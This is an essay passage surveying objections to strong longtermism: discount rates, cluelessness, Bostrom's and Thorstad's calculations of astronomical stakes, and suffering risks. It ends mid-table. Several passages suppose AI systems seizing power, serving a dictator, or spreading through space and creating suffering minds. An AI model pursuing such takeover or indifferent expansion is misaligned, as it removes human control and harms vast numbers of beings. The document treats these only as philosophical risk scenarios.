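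Greaves and MacAskill respond by turning to catastrophes other than extinction. An AI that took power from us could settle other planets with huge numbers of conscious machines working for it. An authoritarian government might use AI police and an AI army to make rebellion impossible, and its ruler might leave an AI successor programmed to preserve his ideology. The population would be very large whether or not we prevented these outcomes, but safety work could affect how well those people or machines lived. Someone can care about that without believing that adding happy lives is good.

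The reply does not satisfy everyone, because the people living under the dictatorship would be different from those who would have lived in freedom. On a "narrow" person-affecting view, two outcomes containing different people can't be compared, so neither is worse. Greaves and MacAskill think this makes narrow views implausible. Climate policy also changes who will be born, so narrow views would imply that we have no welfare-based duty to prevent climate change, which they consider clearly wrong. On a "wide" view, we can match each person in one population with a person in the other and compare how well the two fare. By that comparison, AI catastrophes are very bad.

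Even on a wide view, the case has less room for error. The forum post *Thoughts on "The Case for Strong Longtermism"* notes that in a simple model from an earlier version of the paper, influencing a future world government was only about 30 times as valuable as giving to a bednet charity. That advantage could vanish if someone found a better near-term charity or if the influence didn't last as long as the model assumed. A person-affecting view can therefore be compatible with longtermism, but it shifts the focus from whether humanity survives to what sort of society survives, and it makes the strong version depend on more precise estimates.

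### Do we owe more to people alive now?

Economists often discount future benefits. Longtermists don't object when the reason is that later generations will probably be richer. Pure time preference is different because it gives welfare less weight simply for being later.

Even a small discount rate sharply reduces the weight of the far future. At 1 per cent a year, a constant population that lasts for ever counts for as much as 100 years of it would without discounting. The 10^14 future lives shrink to the equivalent of about 10^10, and AI safety saves 0.01 lives per $100, less than bednets. At 0.01 per cent a year, the future counts for 10,000 years' worth of lives, and AI safety still saves 40 times as many lives per dollar as bednets. Greaves and MacAskill say that their argument would fail with even a modest rate. *Thoughts on "The Case for Strong Longtermism"* adds that the argument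 would still hold if the rate were low enough, or if the population's welfare grew faster than the discount rate.

Hardly any moral philosophers accept a pure time preference, and Stefan Riedener gives a good reason why in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*. He asks us to imagine that the universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years, then carry on without anybody noticing. You would still have just as much reason to buy your partner a birthday present for "tomorrow". Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists, 38 per cent agreed that the rate of pure time preference should be zero.

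A more appealing thought is that we have closer ties to our contemporaries, who include our families and friends, people who have helped us and people we have harmed. Riedener sympathises but does not think these ties can justify a large enough discount on future people's interests. We should still care a great deal about living strangers with whom we have no ties. Helping a quadrillion of them would seem more pressing than almost anything else, and special relationships give us no reason to care less about future people than about these strangers.

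Riedener therefore proposes authenticity and meaning as grounds for ranking far-future people below living strangers. He assumes that life in a million years will be unimaginably different from ours, with forms of art, friendship and virtue that we could not recognise. We can't genuinely appreciate goods we can't picture. A person who organised her life around them would resemble his example of a Zen teacher who finds meditation tedious and doesn't really believe what she teaches. He also argues that helping the distant future adds much less meaning to our lives than helping people now.

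This argument is more persuasive for the goods of the future than for its evils. We may not know what music our descendants will enjoy, but we understand well enough why living in misery under a permanent tyranny would be bad for them. It is also odd to give up saving a thousand distant people because saving them would feel hollow. Riedener still thinks that we should probably do much more for the far future than we do, and objects only to the idea that it should nearly always decide what we ought to do. Many people who stop at this step probably hold a similar position, whether or not they share his reasons.

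### Can anyone foresee the effects?

Cluelessness means having no sufficient reason to think that an act's long-run effects are good rather than bad on balance. Greaves and MacAskill list it among the weakest points in their own case for longtermism, along with the cost-effectiveness figures and the reliance on small probabilities.

Greaves distinguished two kinds of case in 2016. Suppose you go shopping on Tuesday instead of Wednesday. You hold up a few drivers, a couple conceives a child a moment later than they otherwise would have, and a different person is born, which affects the rest of history. Your trip might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might staying at home, and you have no reason to think either more likely. This simple cluelessness is fairly harmless because the unknown effects cancel out in expectation.

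In complex cases, there are definite reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. AI safety research could prevent a catastrophe, but it could also make companies complacent, speed up the development of more powerful systems, or feed a race that ends in war. These possibilities don't mirror each other as the two shopping trips do, so we can't assume they cancel out.

Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to say that safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They accept that we are probably missing important considerations, as a longtermist in the Middle Ages would have been, who might have backed spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, with no idea how much science would matter. Greaves and MacAskill recommend including "everything I haven't thought of" in the calculation and acting on the best estimate available.

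In a series of essays in 2025, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argued that this is not good enough because of our unawareness. Many of the outcomes that could dominate our impact have never occurred to us, and we can describe others only in the vaguest terms, such as "humans settle space". Unlike someone who is merely uncertain, someone who is unaware can't say what each outcome would be worth and how likely it is, so any value they put on "everything else" would be made up.

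DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, reduces the argument to three premises:

- To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we must in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would assign it the higher expected value.
- If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we can have no such expectation either way.
- Our understanding of consequences across the whole future is in fact that coarse.

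He concludes that impartial concern for everyone never justifies preferring one act to another, which is different from saying that the options are equally good. Suppose reasonable estimates of the effect of $100 of safety spending range from 100 lives lost to 100 lives saved. If spending the money were exactly as good as doing nothing, saving one extra life would make it better. But an extra life only shifts the range to between 99 lost and 101 saved, which still doesn't justify preferring either option.

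A common response is that effects we know nothing about should cancel out, as they do in simple cases. DiGiovanni answers that learning of one new consideration changes what we should expect of those still undiscovered, so we have no reason to assume they balance perfectly. Others object that people plan sensibly in everyday life without foreseeing everything. He agrees, but says that in everyday life we understand how our actions work or have a record of success in similar situations, which nobody has for improving the next million years.

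Richard Yetter Chappell rejects the conclusion more firmly than he rejects any particular premise. In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), he compares the argument to radical scepticism about the external world, which is also hard to refute but which almost no one accepts. He says we can reasonably expect that starting a nuclear war would be bad, and an argument that implies otherwise has gone wrong somewhere. It is often very hard to know what would be best, but claiming that no amount of investigation could support a reasonable judgement goes much further. He adds that, as a rule of thumb, acts with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good effects in the long run.

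One reader replied by inventing an "Anti-Richard" who expects the survivors of a nuclear war to build a wiser civilisation, and asked why anyone should trust Chappell's hunch over his. Chappell said that the same question applies to trusting the past as a guide to the future, and that at some point everyone has to judge which claim is more credible. That seems right about nuclear war, but it helps less in choosing between two approaches to AI safety, where sensible people disagree about which would make matters worse.

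In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, ran a contest for criticisms of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it drew 76 essays. The philosopher Elliott Thornley won with an argument that accepts much of DiGiovanni's framework. A toy case gives the idea. Suppose there are two reasonable ways of assigning probabilities, and three options have these expected values:

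| | First assignment | Second assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 0 |
| Option B | 0 | 10 |
| Option C | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 5 | 5 |

None of A, B and C beats another on both assignments, so DiGiovanni would call them incomparable. But tossing a coin between A and B is better than C on both, so we have an impartial reason to prefer the coin toss to C. Thornley suggests discarding options like C and choosing one that is uniquely best on at least one assignment. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, liked the argument but thought that being best on one assignment was weak support for an option. For example, staying at a fairly responsible AI company might be best on one assignment and terrible on another.

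Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed making the verdict a matter of degree. It seems wrong to treat a project whose estimates run from one life lost to 99 saved like one whose estimates run from 100 lost to 100 saved. One of his measures compares the midpoints of the ranges and adjusts for their width. The first project scores 0.98 compared with doing nothing, and the second scores zero. Clifton worried that nobody knows where the ranges begin and end.

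The judges did not award the top prize of up to $50,000 and said that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, but it shows that no essay gave an answer that the argument's defenders found decisive.

The conclusion also depends on which premise a critic rejects. DiGiovanni points out that people who set aside the effects they are clueless about, and act on the rest, should arguably favour near-term causes. People who instead trust their best guess about everything have no obvious reason to leave out stranger considerations, such as what alien civilisations might do with the space we leave empty. If the whole argument succeeds, the impartial case for donating to bednets is no clearer than the case for AI safety, because saving a child from malaria also has effects that run on for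 centuries. On DiGiovanni's account, the remaining reasons to act are those that don't depend on adding up all the consequences, such as compassion for the people in front of us.

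## Why do the stakes become astronomical?

The figure of 10^14 future lives assumes that humanity never leaves Earth. Some longtermists use much larger numbers, up to 10^45 lives and beyond, at which point the far future outweighs the present by so much that almost no other fact about a decision matters. To get there, they add four premises:

- Our descendants can settle other planets and star systems.
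- Minds that run on computers are possible, and their lives count as much as ours.
- Value grows in proportion to the number of good lives.
- The risk of extinction falls low enough for civilisation to last for millions or billions of years.

Anyone who holds the total view already accepts the premise about value. The other premises are mostly predictions, and the one about risk is the most contested.

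### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom made the argument famous in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He started from the thought that stars are burning all over the universe and nobody is using their energy. He then estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

- Stars: about 10^13
- Computing power an advanced civilisation could draw from each star: 10^42 operations a second
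- Computing power needed to run one human mind: about 10^17 operations a second
- Minds that could exist at one time: 10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. For readers who doubt that a computer could have a mind, Bostrom also calculated the loss for biological humans, assuming ten billion around each star. That loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

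Bostrom concluded from this that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a minute fraction of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of that length to lower existential risk by one percentage point. He added that people who give moral weight only to those now alive cannot accept such long delays, a point he later developed in his models of when to launch superintelligence.

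He also thought the argument could work with a weaker premise about value than it seems to need. Perhaps part of what makes a future good is its variety, and extra people add less and less of that. The total still becomes enormous as long as some other significant part of value keeps growing with the number of lives. A critic has to hold that value as a whole levels off to escape the conclusion.

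By 2013 Bostrom's estimate had reached at least 10^52 lives, most of them digital. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) quotes his claim that even if this figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. His inputs actually give 10^30 (10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20), which is ten billion times larger, but the error doesn't change his conclusion.

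### Six possible futures

Greaves and MacAskill use scenarios from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), which gives rough estimates for civilisations of different sizes.

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
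| Solar System, digital minds | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

Most of the population figures are based on the supply of energy. The Sun gives out about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth, so Newberry assumes that the Solar System could support about two billion times as many people as the Earth. For digital minds, he sets aside 1 per cent of the available sunlight and allows each mind 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. For the galaxy, he multiplies by the number of stars, at least 10^11. By that method the Milky Way should support 10^30 biological people per century, but his table lists 10^25. The discrepancy hardly affects the argument because the digital scenario is larger. Newberry also includes a scenario in which civilisation spreads to other galaxies and reaches 10^54 lives,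 which Greaves and MacAskill leave out.

These are estimates of how many people the energy could support. A population does not always grow to its limit, and a civilisation that could fill the galaxy with minds might choose not to. Birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer, and demographers expect the world's population to shrink eventually.

Settling space is the easier premise to defend. The Voyager probes have already left the Solar System, using much weaker propulsion than engineers could build today, and no known physical law would keep people from following. For digital minds, Greaves and MacAskill rely on the leading theories in the philosophy of mind, which allow for non-biological consciousness. Newberry relies more on experts' forecasts of human-level AI, but he admits that such a system need not be a person in the moral sense, so the forecasts are only indirect evidence.

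### Why the largest future dominates

An expected number of lives is an average, and a very large number can dominate an average even when its probability is tiny. Take someone who is 99 per cent sure that humanity will stay on Earth. She gives nearly all the remaining 1 per cent to biological people settling the Solar System, and one chance in a billion to digital minds filling the Milky Way:

- Earth: 0.99 × 10^14 ≈ 10^14
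- Solar System: 0.01 × 10^27 = 10^25
- Milky Way: 10^-9 × 10^45 = 10^36

Her expected number of future lives is about 10^36, and practically all of it comes from the Milky Way scenario, which she thinks has one chance in a billion. Even a 50 per cent chance of extinction next year would only halve the total. To bring it down to about 10^14, she would have to put the probability of the Milky Way scenario at 10^-31 and be almost as dismissive of the others.

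Greaves and MacAskill think this would be overconfident. They ask whether you would be more surprised to look into the future and find that our civilisation had spread across many solar systems, or to win the lottery. Most people would probably be more surprised to win the lottery. But this comparison gives little guidance on how likely the scenario with 10^45 lives is, because that scenario is much more specific, with digital minds living at the limit of the galaxy's resources for ten trillion years.

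### The break-even probability

A billion dollars of bednets saves about 250,000 lives. If 10^45 lives are at stake, the cut in extinction risk that would do as much good is

250,000 ÷ 10^45 = 2.5 × 10^-40

A probability of 2.5 × 10^-40 is roughly the chance of winning a one-in-100-million lottery five times in a row. With 10^14 lives at stake, the break-even cut in extinction risk is 2.5 × 10^-9, or one in 400 million. Someone could at least try to argue about whether a safety programme achieves a cut that small, but nobody could gather evidence about a change of 2.5 × 10^-40. Almost any activity with an imaginable connection to human survival might pass the test, and so might almost any that could accidentally make extinction more likely.

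Whether a number like this should change what anyone does depends on how people should act on tiny probabilities. Tarsney clarifies that the tiny probability is the difference one person's money makes to the risk of extinction. The risk itself may be quite large, much as one vote only slightly changes the chances in an election that either side could win.

### What if the danger never goes away?

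All these sums assume that if we avoid extinction now, we get the long future. The philosopher David Thorstad attacks that assumption in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model that Toby Ord devised. Suppose that each century of human life is worth *v*, and that every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − *r*, through the next as well with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

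*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Now suppose that we can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, but can do nothing about later centuries. If humanity gets through this century, it has this century's value and the expected value of all the later ones, which come to *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or simply *v*/*r*. Our action raises the chance of getting through by *fr*. Its value is

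*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The risk cancels out, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds the same value whether the risk is high or low. With a risk of 20 per cent per century, the whole future is worth only 4*v*, four times as much as one century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival from 80 to 82 per cent, and survival is worth 5*v*, so the gain is 0.1*v*. With a risk of 0.1 per cent per century, survival is worth 1,000*v*, but cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by only 0.01 percentage points, so the gain is again 0.1*v*. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth no more than one extra century.

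Greaves and MacAskill estimated that $1 billion of AI safety work would lower existential risk by at least 1 in 100,000. With 10^45 lives at stake, a reduction of that size would save 10^40 lives in expectation. In Thorstad's model, with ten billion lives and a 20 per cent risk per century, the same reduction would save only 500,000, twice as many as the same money would save if spent on bednets.

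Thorstad then tries assumptions more favourable to longtermists. If value grows by the same amount each century, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 0.5*v*. If it grows with the square of time, the gain is 4.5*v*, and if it grows with the cube, as it might if we spread through space in every direction at a steady speed, the gain is 60.5*v*. Without growth, reducing the risk by a tenth in every future century, which nobody knows how to do, is worth about 0.56*v*. The results become astronomical only when he assumes a lower risk. With cubic growth and a risk of 0.02 per cent per century, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 75 billion times as much as the present century.

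So pessimism about extinction, which many longtermists share, weakens the astronomical argument. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches a similar result in economics. In its model, people cannot protect themselves against extinction by having children who outlive them, so a higher risk of extinction makes them more impatient, which weakens their incentive to prevent it. It concludes that we need binding treaties and other institutions to counteract this impatience.

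Thorstad applied the same criticism to published estimates in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). Bostrom had calculated that if Earth could support 10^16 future lives over a billion years, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. But for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to be below about two in a million per century, around 100,000 times lower than many longtermists think it is now.

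He also reworked Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's study of a $250 billion programme against biological threats. In one of their models, the cost was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If humanity also faces other dangers that add up to a 20 per cent risk per century, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000. If the programme reduces the biological risk only this century, the cost rises to $35,000 to $100,000. Saving a year of life through the best global health charities costs about $100.

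### Are we living through a "time of perils"?

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay the same. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that every technological civilisation goes through a "time of perils", when it is powerful enough to destroy itself but not yet wise enough to avoid doing so. If we survive ours, we may be safe for a very long time, in which case reducing the risk now would be worth much more than *fv*.

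Thorstad agrees that this could rescue the argument, provided that the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. If the period lasts *N* centuries and the later risk is *s*, the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* becomes

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The second term is the value of the safe future multiplied by the extra chance of reaching it. This is what a cut of a tenth is worth if the risk is 20 per cent during the dangerous period:

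| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, she should do a great deal to survive it. If it lasts for a year, she is almost certain to die whatever she does, and would be better off enjoying the days she has.

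Even 160 centuries is far short of the 10^11 centuries in the Milky Way scenarios. An expected lifespan that long would require a civilisation's risk to settle at about one in 100 billion per century.

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a fall in risk and finds none strong enough. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad replies that they do not explain how this would reduce the risk by so much. Greater unity, for example, would help because a single country has too little reason to protect everyone else. But a united world would have only 20 times as much reason to act as a country with 5 per cent of the world's people, and the multiple is smaller for India and China, which each have more than 15 per cent.

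Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model gives a more precise reason to expect the risk to fall. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety, and the risk should eventually approach zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments, but he objects that in the model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists worry about new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a device for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. And Aschenbrenner's result assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which they clearly do not do now.

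Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six from all causes. Thorstad doubts that an AI able to take over the Earth would leave a colony on Mars alone. Colonies many light years apart would be safer, but we probably won't have them for millennia.

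Thorstad leaves out a fourth reason to expect the danger to pass, saying that it raises too many questions for one paper. A well-behaved superintelligence might gain enough power to suppress every other threat, including hostile AI. This is a large omission, because many people who worry about AI consider it the main reason for hope. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* defends it in reply to him. Some dangers, such as nuclear war, recur for as long as the weapons exist, but the arrival of superintelligence may be a transition that we have to survive only once. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a rate economists have used, would give humanity one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years, which is much too low according to the post. It suggests a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will make us safe for good. When a reader asked why not 0.5 or 50 per cent, the author said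 it was a subjective judgement.

### Is a small chance of safety enough?

Longtermists can try to win the argument with a probability much lower than 5 per cent. Richard Yetter Chappell objects to Thorstad setting aside the idea of a time of perils because the arguments for it are "inconclusive". Even a 1 per cent chance that the danger will pass and leave an astronomically large future makes the expected value astronomical. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, also defends the large numbers. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, the blogger gives Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 lives a 0.01 per cent chance of being right, which still leaves 10^48 expected lives.

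Thorstad calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10)*. He points out that the required version of the time of perils needs risk to be very high now, fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and then stay low for a million years or more. He sees no obvious reason to put the probability of all this near 1 per cent, or even near 10^-15. Most detailed stories about the far future deserve tiny probabilities, because there are countless incompatible ones. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas songs for ever. He also warns that longtermists make the same move about population size, decision theory and moral theory, and that their estimate of the stakes loses some zeros each time.

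Chappell replied that the time of carols is far less credible than the time of perils, and that he had used 1 per cent only to illustrate how expected value works. He is right that showing a claim is unproven does not show that its probability is negligible, but, as Thorstad says, someone still has to argue for the probability.

If 10^45 lives are at stake, even a 10^-15 chance of that future is worth 10^25 lives per billion dollars, on Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of what AI safety spending achieves. The chance would have to fall to about 2.5 × 10^-35 before bednets did as well. With 10^24 lives at stake, a 10^-15 chance is worth only 10,000 lives per billion dollars, far fewer than bednets save. Thorstad can therefore answer the more moderate estimates by doubting the evidence, but to answer the largest ones he also needs a reason to ignore very small probabilities.

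### Longtermism without the largest numbers

Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10^24, but they sympathise with readers who don't want the whole case to depend on "tiny credences in highly speculative scenarios". They therefore repeat their calculations with smaller estimates. At 10^18 lives, which requires only a one-in-a-billion chance that biological people settle the Solar System, $100 spent on finding asteroids saves 0.3 lives, 12 times as many as the same amount spent on bednets. Spending $100 on pandemic prevention saves 200 lives, and spending it on AI safety saves a million. These figures still assume that survival now would secure the long future, so Thorstad's objection applies to them as much as to the larger ones.

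Other people reject the numbers because they reject one of the premises. Someone who doubts that software can be conscious has to remove the table's digital rows, but the biological rows still go up to 10^36. Someone who thinks extra lives add less and less value can care about the next thousand generations without being swayed by a galaxy full of extra lives. A few accept the doomsday argument, which Newberry considers too contentious to change his estimates.

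Thorstad's conclusion is more limited than his title may suggest. He accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth funding for the sake of people alive today, and sympathizes somewhat with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophes. *Extinction risk and longtermism* goes further by defending concern for the far future without relying on astronomical numbers. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, whose descendants might live with the consequences for a very long time. Greenhouse gases will affect people and other species for thousands of years, and we can do something about them now.

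## Why do some move from extinction to astronomical suffering?

An estimate of 10^45 future lives doesn't measure how good those lives would be. Strong longtermists usually assume that most would be good, but a civilisation able to fill the galaxy with happy minds could also fill it with miserable ones. The suffering would then be multiplied by the same huge number that makes survival look so important. Some people who accept the argument up to this point think preventing the worst futures matters more than preventing extinction.

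They fear s-risks (the "s" stands for suffering), which are risks of astronomical suffering, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. The idea goes back to Brian Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011). David Althaus and Lukas Gloor turned it into a proposal about priorities in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works mainly on s-risks.

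An s-risk need not be an existential risk. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that adds 10^25 unhappy individuals to a future with 10^35 happy ones. Humanity's prospects would be almost intact, since only one mind in ten billion would be unhappy, but there would be about a quadrillion times as many unhappy individuals as there are people alive today. Conversely, a painless extinction would be an existential catastrophe that added no suffering.

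Putting s-risks first takes three further premises:

- Futures with vast suffering are likely enough to worry about.
- Work today can make them less likely.
- Either suffering counts for more than happiness, or so few people work on preventing it that extra effort achieves more.

Tobias Baumann's introduction to s-risks for the Center for Reducing Suffering likewise appeals both to people who think s-risks are especially important morally and to people who only think they are neglected.

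### How could it happen?

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts s-risks by their source. Some would be side effects of large projects, some would be deliberate, and some would arise in nature without anyone's involvement.

The main worry about AI is that it could cause suffering as a side effect. Althaus and Gloor describe a powerful system that spreads through space in pursuit of some goal, building worker robots, factories and supercomputers. If some of these could suffer, and the system's goal did not take suffering into account, it would create suffering minds for even a slight gain in efficiency. Tomasik gives the example of learning algorithms that resemble the pain systems in our brains. A civilisation might run them everywhere simply because they are useful. Its scientists might also simulate evolution on millions of planets, including all the animals that die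 painfully soon after birth.

Deliberate suffering could come from cruelty, for instance under a sadistic ruler whom nobody could remove. It could also come from conflict, where a ruthless side can threaten to create suffering unless its compassionate opponent gives in. Natural suffering may exist among wild animals on other planets, and people might add to the number of such animals by bringing life to lifeless worlds.

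Each of these stories is speculative, but Althaus and Gloor reply that only one of them has to come true. Ten independent scenarios with a probability of 1 per cent each would give a chance of nearly 10 per cent that at least one happens. This argument works only if 1 per cent is a fair guess for each, and they admit that one could draw up a similar list of happy accidents. They think the bad accidents are more likely, because more arrangements of matter produce strong suffering than produce anything we would value highly. Two precedents are better evidence. Natural selection, a process without intentions, produced a great deal of pain in wild animals, and factory farming shows that people with decent values can cause suffering on a huge scale when it is convenient.

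Tomasik puts the chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70 per cent. Life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that used the rest could run vastly more minds. Total suffering would rise unless it were extremely rare among them. But his estimate leaves out happiness, so someone could accept it and still expect a wonderful future on balance.

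### When does survival stop being good?

Suppose that, if humanity survives, a good future is nine times as likely as an equally large bad one. Call the value of the good future *V*, and let *w* be the number of times more heavily we weight suffering than happiness. The expected value of surviving is

0.9*V* − 0.1*wV*

This is positive when *w* is below 9 and zero when *w* is 9. Above 9, survival is bad in expectation, even though the future will probably be good. The table compares making survival one percentage point more likely with shifting one percentage point of probability from the bad future to the good one.

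| Weight on suffering (*w*) | Value of making survival more likely | Value of making a good future more likely than a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008*V* | 0.02*V* |
| 4 | 0.005*V* | 0.05*V* |
| 9 | 0 | 0.10*V* |
| 10 | −0.001*V* | 0.11*V* |

The top row gives suffering no extra weight, and improving the future still does two and a half times as much good per percentage point as raising the chance of survival. Even replacing a bad future with an empty one would be worth 0.01*V*, slightly more than the same gain in survival. So someone can put s-risks first without holding an unusual view about suffering, if they think a percentage point takes about the same resources either way, or fewer for s-risks. Althaus and Gloor think it may take fewer, since creating a splendid future requires getting nearly everything right, while avoiding the worst ones might not. They also expected to find opportunities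 that needed few resources, because in 2016 they knew of no organisation besides their own that had made s-risks its main focus.

The nine-to-one ratio is only an illustration. Prominent effective altruists had privately told Althaus and Gloor that they expected a million times as much happiness as suffering. At that ratio, survival would be worth having even if suffering counted a thousand times as much as happiness. Althaus and Gloor call this estimate overconfident because there are many sources of suffering nobody has thought of yet, but they agree that the ratio is above one, perhaps well above it. They compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets on the possible futures, where the number of tickets you want depends on how you weigh the prizes against the penalties.

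### Why give suffering more weight?

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give special priority to reducing suffering. Some of its supporters multiply suffering by a fixed number, as in the table. Others say that no amount of happiness can make up for the most extreme suffering. A person-affecting view could also lead someone to move from extinction to astronomical suffering, provided they still think that adding miserable lives is bad.

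One argument for these views is a harsher version of the repugnant conclusion. The total view implies that a world of blissful people with no suffering is worse than a world with billions of people in constant agony, provided the second world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Giving suffering ten times the weight does not avoid this, because ten times as many barely happy people would outweigh the agony again. Some people therefore conclude that happiness can never outweigh extreme suffering, which would mean that no ratio of good futures to bad ones is high enough to make up for the bad ones.

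The usual objection is that we cannot picture an enormous number of happy lives, so our intuition gives them too little weight. The essayist Magnus Vinding, who wrote a book defending suffering-focused ethics, thinks there are also biases in the other direction. Creatures who felt that life was not worth its suffering would have left few descendants, so we should expect to find life worthwhile whether or not it is. Both explanations seem plausible, but neither shows what the right weight is. The strictest view, that nothing can make up for extreme suffering, also requires an awkward line between extreme suffering and the rest. No amount of happiness could outweigh a pain just over that line, even though enough happiness could outweigh a slightly milder one.

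### Would a surviving humanity do more good than harm?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that even people who worry about suffering have reason to favor humanity's survival. Most people would rather see others happy than miserable. Our descendants will probably have more knowledge than we do, more time to reflect, and the technology to act on their conclusions. We should therefore expect them to shape the future in ways we would approve of if we thought it through.

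Factory farming counts against this optimism. Someone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would reduce the suffering people cause would have been badly wrong, and people may find it even harder to sympathise with digital minds than with chickens. Future people may also share our values and still do harm, if those values favour spreading life wherever possible.

In one estimate, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic goals as on anti-altruistic ones, and find that humanity would relieve more suffering elsewhere in the universe than it caused. The result reverses if the ratio is 10 to 1, and nobody has evidence showing which ratio is more realistic.

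They also argue that if we do not settle space, someone worse might. Tomasik works through an example that counts only suffering. Let colonisation by aliens cause one unit of suffering, and colonisation by humans who keep control of it half a unit. If there is a 50 per cent chance that we lose control to a hostile AI or to some other force no kinder than the aliens, the expected harm of our going is

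(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75

Our colonizing space is then the lesser evil only if there is more than a 75 per cent chance that aliens would otherwise colonize the same region. Tomasik doubts that anyone can be that confident, though he admits that other inputs would give a different answer.

Much of the practical work is easier to judge than you might expect from these sums. AI safety research may lower both the risk of extinction and the risk that a hostile AI creates suffering. Preventing nuclear war also prevents the brutal societies that survivors might form. Shelters that help a few people survive a catastrophe are harder to judge. Althaus and Gloor fear that rebuilding might produce worse values and fiercer arms races than we have now.

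People in this debate who expect the future to be bad do not generally propose causing extinction. Violence would discredit their cause, and a failed attempt could leave the world crueller. Tomasik instead wants suffering reducers to let others pursue space settlement in return for stronger safeguards against suffering. He expects supporters of settlement to hold most of the power anyway, so he would rather have some influence over their plans than a tiny chance of stopping them.

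### Can caution alone favour extinction?

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew (2022) reaches a disturbing result by dropping expected value, without giving suffering any extra weight. In his example, a birdwatcher can visit a reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second trip has the higher expected value, 50, but choosing the first seems perfectly reasonable.

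Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows this kind of caution. The weight of an outcome is *R*(the probability of doing at least that well) minus *R*(the probability of doing better), where *R* is a function. If *R*(*x*) = *x*, the weights are just the probabilities. Pettigrew uses *R*(*x*) = *x*^1.5, which shifts weight towards the worst outcomes. With this function, an even chance of seeing 100 birds or none is worth about as much as seeing 35 birds for certain.

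He then imagines four futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life. The weights in the last column follow from his function.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
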